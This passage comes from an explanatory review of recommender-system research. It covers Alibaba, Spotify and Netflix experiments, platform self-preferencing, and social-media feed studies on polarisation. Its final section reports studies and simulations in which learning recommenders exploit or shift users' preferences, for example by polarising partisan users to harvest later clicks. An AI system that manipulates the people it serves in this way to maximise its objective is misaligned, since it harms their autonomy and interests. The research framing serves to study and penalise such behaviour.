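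The study covers one kind of recommendation, the list of items that other customers also bought, which at the time was the same for everyone who viewed a product. E-books were overrepresented among the surges. The records didn't identify purchases, so the 25 per cent applies to page visits and may not apply to sales.

### Alibaba's homepage without personal data

A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested personalised recommendations on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019. It involved 555,800 customers who opened the app and looked at its homepage recommendations. For a randomly chosen group of them, the recommender could not use personal data, such as age or past clicks and purchases. It still used data on products and merchants, so it mostly recommended popular products.

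The recommendations became much less varied. According to CKGSB, a Chinese business school, the number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took up 90 per cent of the recommended slots. Customers quickly lost interest, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* that the share of displayed products that people clicked on fell from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent. The value of sales per customer from homepage recommendations fell by 81 per cent.

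*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, the main article on the experiment, reports greater losses for merchants with niche products, which a popularity ranking rarely shows. Yuan and colleagues report that customers with more to gain from online shopping also lost more, while experienced customers adapted better.

Customers without personalised recommendations looked at 7 per cent more products through search and bought 6.4 per cent more there. This extra search activity made up for only 7 per cent of the lost clicks but 53 per cent of the lost sales, presumably because people often know what they want to buy when they search.

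The same numbers allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. If a 6.4 per cent rise in search sales replaced half of the lost homepage sales, customers must normally have spent almost seven times as much through search as through the homepage. That would mean combined sales fell by about 5 per cent. The 81 per cent figure covers the same customers on the same day but counts only the homepage, just as the higher figure for the vaccination reminders counted only UCLA Health.

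This experiment also comes close to the test of hypernudges suggested earlier, because it compares recommendations adapted to each person with recommendations chosen for the average customer. Personalisation quadrupled the homepage click rate but had a much smaller effect on total spending, at least over one day.

Yuan and colleagues also found signs that recommendations can create demand. Without personal data, the homepage showed over 320 per cent more furniture and groceries, and customers looked at 26 per cent more of these products through search. They tended to use general search words, which suggests that they had got an idea from the homepage but not a particular product. The homepage showed 91 per cent fewer clothes, but customers looked at 9 per cent more of them through search. When people saw less of something they had recently been interested in, they used longer, more specific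 searches, as shoppers with a purchase already in mind would. In some other categories, such as shoes and baby clothes, search did not clearly rise to replace the missing recommendations.

One day is too short to show how customers would behave if the change were permanent. They might learn to go straight to the search box, which would reduce the loss, or start using another shop, which would increase it. Alibaba would also have time to design a better recommender that didn't need personal data.

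### Variety for each person and for everybody

The shift at Alibaba from millions of products to a few popular ones raises the question of whether recommendations usually make people's choices more alike. They can add variety to each person's choices while reducing it across the whole market. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four users and four items. At first each user consumes a different item: A, B, C or D. A recommender then persuades all four to consume both A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but nobody consumes C or D any more.

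The reverse can also happen. If four people all listen to A and B, and a recommender then steers each of them towards a different speciality, each person listens to a narrower range while the group as a whole covers more items.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed two weeks of data from an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer that sold everything from groceries to films. The retailer showed no recommendations to most of its 1.1 million visitors. One group saw what other viewers of the same product had also viewed, and another saw what its buyers had also bought. Recommendations based on purchases raised the number of items per buyer by 5 per cent, from 2.44 to 2.56.

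Total sales became more concentrated with both kinds of recommendation. With purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling product subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2 to 5.6 per cent, and the top five's share rose from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Niche products sold more than they did without recommendations, but popular ones gained more, so the niche share of the market shrank.

For individual customers the results were less clear. Individual film buyers bought from a significantly wider range of genres. Across the whole shop, the average customer's purchases seemed slightly more varied, but Lee and Hosanagar do not treat the difference as statistically significant. Most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, so there was little variety to measure. Customers did more often combine purchases from different popular subcategories. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that recommendations led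 people to explore, but sent similar people to the same new products. This resembles the growing similarity in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. The retailer also retrained its program on new data, in its case every three days.

Holtz and colleagues found the second pattern at the music service Spotify. In spring 2019, Spotify put a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app for 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played a podcast there. One group saw a personalised list based mainly on the music each person listened to. The other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

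Personalisation raised the number of podcasts people played by 29 per cent. To measure variety, the researchers sorted podcasts into 13 categories and calculated each listener's entropy:

entropy = −Σ (share of category × natural logarithm of that share)

A listener's variety score is 0 if they play only comedy and 0.69 if they divide their listening equally between comedy and news. The average score was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations, but variety across all listeners was 6 per cent higher.

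The average could be lower even if personalisation narrowed nobody's listening. It includes only people who played a podcast, and the personalised list led many people who would otherwise have played none to try one. Someone who tries a single podcast usually has an entropy of 0, so adding such people lowers the average even if nobody else changes. Holtz and colleagues therefore say that this part of their result is not causal. The estimate for variety across listeners also depends on what personalisation is compared with, because showing many people the same ten podcasts is bound to concentrate listening.

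When Netflix tested its improved recommender, variety rose both for individual subscribers and across all subscribers together. Subscribers played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration across all subscribers by squaring each title's share of plays and adding up the results. Two films with half the plays each score 0.5 on this index, while a 90-10 split scores 0.82. The index fell by 1.2 per cent for plays and 5.7 per cent for recommendations.

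| Experiment | What it compared | Variety for each person | Variety for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, online shop | Recommendations with none | Higher for films, no clear change overall | Lower |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Personalised with popular podcasts | Lower among people who listened, possibly because more people tried just one podcast | Higher |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Improved with older personalised recommendations | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

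The three results are compatible because each experiment changed something different. The quality of the recommender also matters. Programs that learn from past behaviour have the most data on popular items and tend to recommend them when predictions about a person's tastes are uncertain. Better programs need less data to find a good match. At Netflix, the improvements moved viewing from the most popular 5 per cent of titles to moderately popular ones, but changed little for the least popular half, for which there was still too little data. In simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues, going back to matrix factorisation raised the concentration index by 37.5 per cent, almost as much as showing everyone the most popular titles. Lee and Hosanagar tested a standard method from 2001, so a modern shop might concentrate sales less than the one in their experiment did.

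More variety isn't always better for the viewer. In the Netflix experiment, people finished more titles and gave more thumbs up, but the average quality of the titles was similar to before, and slightly worse by some measures. The extra titles probably included some that people tried and didn't much like.

### Recommendations in the seller's interest

Spotify wanted to expand its podcast business and designed its podcast row to increase listening. Many subscribers may have been glad to discover podcasts, but the company would have had a reason to promote them even if they weren't. A platform that sells its own products, or earns more from some sellers than others, has a similar reason to put certain offers first.

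In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) use the term for a platform's ability to influence what customers notice and choose when sellers also depend on that platform to reach them. A small shop with a biased window display can influence its customers, but it lacks recommendation power because its suppliers can sell elsewhere. Franck and Peitz also compare independent advice with 15 other objectives that a recommender may serve, including selling the platform's own offers, displaying paid placements and learning about people's preferences.

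In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), they give a simple formula that a platform could use to rank offers:

score = v − α × p

Here v is the estimated value of the product to the customer, p is its price and α is the weight on price. Suppose a customer values one kettle at £60 and it costs £50, and values another at £45 and it costs £25. If α is 0, the first kettle scores 60 and the second 45, so the first ranks higher. If α is 1, the score is what the customer gains after paying, and the second kettle ranks higher, with 20 against 10.

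A platform can have a legitimate reason to ignore price. A higher price moves money from the customer to the seller, so if the platform weighs their interests equally and the two kettles cost the same to produce, price cancels out and α should be 0. But a platform that takes a 15 per cent commission also has a financial reason to ignore price, because it earns £7.50 on the first kettle and £3.75 on the second. Customers who see the first kettle at the top can't tell which reason the platform had for putting it there.

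In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, Google Shopping, in general search results. The Commission found that Google displayed this service prominently at or near the top of the results, and that its ranking algorithms demoted competing comparison sites but not Google Shopping. On average, the highest-ranked competitor appeared only on the fourth page.

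Google replied that people usually prefer links that go straight to a product over links to another site where they have to search again. It also argued that comparison sites had lost business because shoppers had moved to companies like Amazon and eBay. Both claims are plausible, and a competitor's traffic can fall for several reasons. But if people clearly preferred Google's service, it should have been able to reach the top under the rules that applied to everyone else. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

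The experiments at Alibaba, Spotify and Netflix don't measure how much a company changes what people buy when its recommendations favour its own offers. None of them compared a ranking that served customers with one that favoured the company's offers, and Alibaba's homepage had no paid listings. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how the platform would have ranked items without the bias, which is difficult if the platform has several objectives at once.

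Franck and Peitz point out that sellers respond to the rules of a ranking, which further complicates estimates of its effect. If a platform started to give more weight to low prices, customers would at first see cheaper kettles. Over the following months, sellers might cut their prices to rank higher, or leave the platform because they could no longer make a profit. An estimate that leaves out these responses could even be wrong about whether customers gain or lose. A short experiment on a random group of customers has to leave them out, because sellers have little reason to change their prices for a ranking that most of their customers never see.

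## Do social media feeds change what people think and do?

The experiments on shops and streaming services measured clicks, purchases and viewing, which the companies had designed their recommenders to increase. A social media company that ranks posts to get more replies and shares may also change its users' political opinions, intentionally or not. Feeds are the best-tested ranking systems that might change opinions as well as choices, and the results look contradictory at first.

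Many of the experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Somebody who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 30 has a gap of 50 degrees. Affective polarisation is separate from opinions about policy, and a feed could change one without the other.

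### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

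About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The study therefore measures the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched to the algorithm | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
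| Average share of policy priorities that match those of Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account on X | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events (95 per cent range 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who switched it on was then more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who left it off. Switching the algorithm off had an effect close to zero (0.02), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size. Neither switch changed affective polarisation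 or which party people supported.

Several hundred participants also let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20 per cent more often and liberal posts 3 per cent more often. The average post in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes. The political shift may therefore have been a side effect of ranking for engagement, in which case it would not count as steering in the strict sense. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

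The researchers' explanation for the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so the activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off. At the end of the study, people who had switched to the algorithm would have had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

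The table also fits this explanation because, after seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as its long-standing users, as would be expected if the algorithm had already changed the long-standing users' opinions. But the similarity could be a coincidence, because the two groups differed in age, education and race.

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that the effect lasts is based on comparing different people. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for known differences between the groups, but they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently for reasons the survey did not measure. The result for switching the algorithm on also comes from only 1,206 people. It seems to reflect changes among Republicans and independents more than Democrats,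 though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta worked with outside academics to study its platforms Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). In one of their experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

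Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil and more from moderate friends. Yet their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

Cunningham (2023) examined how large an effect this experiment and two related ones could have missed. One of the other two removed reshared posts from the feed, and the other showed people less from like-minded sources. All three experiments estimated effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or nearly 0.03 a year. An effect equal to a year's growth would therefore have been at the edge of what the experiments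 could detect. On average, participants had spent only about six weeks on the altered feed when they answered the questions on polarisation.

Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments measure, because they change one person's feed for a few weeks and leave that person's friends and family as they were. If so, the results are compatible with social media having caused all of the growth in polarisation. Cunningham doubts that it did, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries have seen no similar rise.

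A separate dispute concerns the feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the election to make misinformation less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

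Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, its share without them would still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but by about 22 per cent, or about half the reported gap. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly.

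The criticism is weaker against the finding on attitudes. It shows that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one, so an ordinary ranked feed might have had a larger effect, but it gives no direct evidence of this. The question matters outside academia because Meta has cited the research as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Repeating the experiment could help, but Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that companies are now very unlikely to agree to another such collaboration.

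### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

Critics of YouTube have made the stronger claim that its recommendations radicalise people by leading them to more and more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on a website they built to resemble YouTube, using real videos and recommendations from the service. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

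In the first three experiments, each person started with one video and then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others two took each side. This design let people choose freely, as they do on YouTube, while the researchers controlled the options. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to a fixed series of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme.

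The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they spent on the site, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The method could detect such an effect, since the choice of the first video did change the opinions of people with moderate views.

Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, though, and a rabbit hole is supposed to work over months. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 after criticism, so the older version may have been worse. The researchers tried to allow for this by using recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones.

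Liu and colleagues also review research that gives some reason to doubt that the rabbit hole exists. One team found that people often reach political videos through links on other websites, and another found that viewers of extreme channels tend to subscribe to them already. Studies with automated accounts disagree about how far YouTube leads right-wing users towards extreme videos. One found that the videos became only slightly more extreme as the account followed successive recommendations. In a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, Haroon and colleagues got people to watch more balanced news, but again found no detectable effect on their attitudes.

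### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it showed users more political posts but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects of such changes could cancel out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only one kind of content. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X, and a language model scored the political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile.

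The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. The extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while comparison groups kept their usual order. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint, reports results for 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Short surveys inside the feed also found less anger and sadness when there were fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The changes had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

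Two degrees is a small change given that the first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts. The estimate is also imprecise, ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended. Participants used X on a computer and already had a fair amount of politics in their feeds, so the effect on a typical user may be smaller. The result shows that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party more, but not that X's ranking does so overall, because that depends on how many hostile posts people would see without the ranking.

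Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, each promoting posts the researchers thought might reduce hostility. One alternative favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

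With the five alternatives combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly the size of effect that would have been hard to detect in the Meta experiments. The gap between the two parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues compare to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation. By Cunningham's figures, 0.027 standard deviations is closer to one year, so the comparison depends on the measure. The experiment also had ten main outcomes, so this result could be due to chance. But the effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the result is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

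The new feeds had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The rise on X suggests that the company's own ranking was not maximising use, so a less hostile feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform.

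*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports an experiment on Bluesky in the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans to a feed ranked for engagement, a chronological feed or a new feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Ranking for engagement amplified toxic and moralised political posts. The new ranking reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable.

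### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | More conservative opinions on policy and current events, no change in affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm switched off | 3 months | None detected |
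| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube | More one-sided recommendations | One session | No substantial effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X | Five less hostile rankings | 6 months | Affective polarisation down by 0.027 standard deviations |

The experiments on X and on Meta's platforms are more consistent than headlines suggest. Both found no change in attitudes when people stopped using the algorithm, and neither found any effect on affective polarisation. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested what happens when people start using it. If a feed changes people mostly in their first weeks or months, an experiment on long-standing users starts too late to detect the change. Most users of any big platform have had a ranked feed for years, so researchers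 will find it hard to recruit people it hasn't already influenced.

Duration probably matters too, but the shortest trial on a real feed found an effect and the three-month trial did not. Duration seems to matter less than how directly an experiment changed the content that might affect the attitude it measured. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, removed most of the hostile posts and then measured hostility. People may also change their minds about a current event more easily than about a party they have supported for decades. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality (2024)*, a one-week trial of the two feeds on X, found that the news people saw changed quickly and substantially, while their opinions of their news and the platform stayed largely the same.

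The effect of changing a feed also depends on when the change is made. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed month by month and found that it raised engagement in about a third of the months, although such a switch usually lowers it. A single experiment during one election can't show how much its result depends on timing. Companies also keep changing their algorithms, as Tucker and Allen note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Browser extensions make experiments easier to repeat because researchers don't need a company's help. So far, though, these extensions have worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

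### How ranking changes what people write

All of these experiments compare readers with other readers. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this misses a second effect. Ranking gives some messages a bigger audience, and people who post learn which ones and, over time, write more of them. That changes what everyone can read, including people who never use the ranked feed.

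Suppose a politician writes ten posts a week, two of which attack opponents. The feed's ranking shows the attacks to twice as many people as the other posts, so after a year the politician is writing five attacks a week. Researchers then move a random half of the politician's followers to a chronological feed. Both halves can still see five attacks a week, and the experiment measures only the effect of changing their order. The ranking also led to the three extra attacks, but comparing the two groups can't show their effect because both groups receive them.

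This is another form of the interference problem in the traffic experiments. A study could find no effect on readers whether feeds have a large effect on public debate or none at all, and this argument alone doesn't establish which is true.

There is less evidence on people who write posts than on people who read them. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, built a mathematical model in which users' behaviour affects the ranking and the ranking affects what users see next. In the model, giving more weight to likes and shares amplifies misinformation. Stray and colleagues cite research that observed creators adapting to algorithms. They expect their own rankings would have reduced polarisation further if every user had received them, because politicians and journalists would have had a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

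In a direct test, a platform could show the calmer posts of randomly chosen authors to more people and see whether those authors went on to write more calm posts than other authors did. The test would have to run for months to give the authors time to notice the difference in reach. It would work best in a small country or a separate community, where the platform could change the ranking for all readers at once.

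### Paying people to stay away

Some researchers have paid people to stop using a platform, which removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments on Facebook in support of their explanation. In the first, in 2018, people who stayed away for about a month scored lower on an index of political polarisation. In the second, during the 2020 election, those who stayed away reported slightly less support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

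Cunningham looked more closely at the 2018 experiment and found that it is weaker evidence than it seems. The polarisation index fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but much of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who leave Facebook naturally see less of such news, and seeing less of it is not what researchers usually mean by polarisation. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. The two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly either.

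Time spent on social media is a poor measure of compulsive use, meaning use that people would themselves prefer to cut down. Guess and colleagues found that people spent much less time on a chronological feed, but they may have left because it was dull. Experiments that pay people to use social media less are better evidence of compulsion. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to reduce their use for a limited period and found that they continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that earlier use had created a habit. People also used social media substantially less when the researchers gave them a way to limit their own future use. They would not have needed such limits if they had full control over their habits. From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per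 cent of social media use.

The exact figure depends on the model, but the experiment is good evidence that a sizeable part of social media use is not what people would choose in advance. It doesn't show how much of that use comes from ranking, since messages from friends, notifications and endless scrolling can also form habits. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed, offer everyone the same tool for limiting their own use, and see which group sets stricter limits.

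## Can a recommender change what people want?

Social media use can create habits, which change what people do later but not necessarily what they want. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person wants, caused by exposure to a system. Such a shift is hard to detect, because people whose tastes stay the same also behave differently when their options change. Somebody who watches more cookery videos in June than in May may have come to like cookery more, or may just have seen more of them on the opening screen.

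### Russell's argument about clicks

The best-known argument that recommenders cause such shifts comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise clicks. They can get clicks by showing people things they already like, but Russell argues that it works better "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", since it is easier to find things a predictable user will click on. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so an algorithm could push people towards extremes without anybody at the company intending it.

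A recommender can learn to change what people want only if what it shows them affects what they want later, its objective counts their later clicks, and it can discover a series of recommendations that exploits the effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that a recommender can have an incentive to change people's tastes and still not learn to do it.

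Some recommenders have objectives that don't count later clicks. X's published formula adds up the predicted responses to a single post, so it does not account for a viewer's tastes next month. A program that uses reinforcement learning can account for them, because it learns from the rewards that follow a whole series of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use this method.

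Russell's claim about extreme views is a further assumption. He supports it by saying that it is hard to imagine articles that only die-hard centrists would click on. Predictability alone doesn't produce clicks, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

### An example with two states and two items

Suppose a video service can recommend either a documentary or a talk show full of shouting. A viewer starts out curious, and clicks on the documentary 50 per cent of the time and the talk show 30 per cent. After five recommendations of the talk show, the viewer is hooked, and from then on clicks on it 80 per cent of the time and the documentary 20 per cent.

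| Number of recommendations | Expected clicks if the service always recommends the documentary | Expected clicks if it always recommends the talk show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.5** | 0.3 |
| 5 | **2.5** | 1.5 |
| 8 | **4.0** | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | **4.7** |
| 30 | 15.0 | **21.5** |

A program that maximises the next click recommends the documentary every time, and the viewer stays curious. A program that maximises clicks over 30 recommendations recommends the talk show instead. It gets 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 clicks while the viewer is still curious and 25 × 0.8 = 20 afterwards. That is one click fewer than the documentary would get over the first five recommendations, but 7.5 more over the remaining 25.

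The second program needs only records showing that people click on the talk show more after the service has recommended it several times. It needs no information about the viewer's state of mind. But the program could not detect this pattern if the service had never recommended the talk show to curious viewers.

### Simulated recommenders that exploit their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examined whether designers can make a program short-sighted to prevent it from exploiting changes it causes in the data it later receives. Such changes, called "auto-induced distributional shift", can be good, as when a collision warning prevents accidents. The researchers were concerned that a harmless-looking change in training might lead even a short-sighted program to exploit these shifts.

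They first tested this in a simple game with two moves. One move, cooperating, lowers the program's immediate reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. A program that counts only the immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still optimized only for its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score better at each comparison, so they were more likely to be kept.

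Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a news recommender. Putting an article at the top of the page made the simulated readers more interested in its topic, and readers with little interest in the top article used the service less. Selecting among copies of the recommender produced accurate recommenders sooner, but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news simulation.

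The readers' interests changed because the researchers built the simulation that way. They found that selection can bring back a long-term objective that the designers thought they had left out. Engineers select in a similar way when they test several versions of a recommender for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement, but the simulation can't show whether this favours versions that change people's tastes.

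The mix of readers also affects measurements of their views. If moderate readers leave a news site, the remaining readers will be more extreme on average even if nobody's views have changed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated something closer to Russell's example. Their program could recommend 30 articles to each user, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user at first clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side would make partisan users keener on their own side, raising their click rate on its articles to as much as 75 per cent.

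The program learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mainly recommended articles from the opposing side, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it recommended articles from the user's own side and got extra clicks. For the strongly left-wing user, the second stage lost about two clicks and the third gained up to five. The program did not try to polarise centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully change.

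A much simpler program got a similar number of clicks. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that their program kept learning to polarise people when a less harmful strategy worked about as well. This suggests that a company would have lost few clicks by choosing the simpler program.

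Real partisans probably do not react as strongly as the simulated ones did. In the experiments on imitation YouTube and on real feeds, changing the recommendations had little or no detectable effect on people's opinions. If people's views barely move, a program has little to exploit. Tastes in films may be easier to change than political views. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 agents based on a language model were shown only action and horror films, and they tended to rate such films higher after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But real viewers might have become bored.

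### Estimating a shift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before companies launch a new recommender, they estimate how it would change people's tastes. A company would train a model on records of what it showed people and what they chose. The model infers each person's current tastes from these choices and predicts how those tastes will change. The company can then run the new recommender on simulated users. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the method needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices.

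The researchers tested the idea on simulated users who gradually adopted tastes they expected the service to satisfy. Users with some tastes chose less randomly than others and so were easier to engage, much as Russell supposes. The table shows engagement valued in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

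| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but what users consumed was worth about nothing when judged by their original tastes. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, though less, so a short planning horizon alone doesn't prevent accidental changes.

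The penalty greatly improved the last two values, which is unsurprising because the researchers had added both to the program's objective. It also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 per cent, a loss that a company might not accept voluntarily. However, engagement was only 8 per cent lower than with the short-sighted recommender.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing people's tastes would help a recommender meet its objective, and they acknowledge that real services may differ. They use random recommendations to approximate how tastes would change "naturally", without a recommender. But a random selection still comes from the company's catalogue, and people without a recommender would hear about films from friends and critics, whose suggestions are not random.

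### Evidence from people

In the laboratory, a displayed rating can change the preferences that people report. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three controlled experiments, two of them on television programmes. People rated the programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the one the recommender displayed. The same researchers studied songs in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*. According to the Carlson School, the business school where some of them work, each extra star on a five-star scale raised what people would pay for a song by 10 to 15 per cent.

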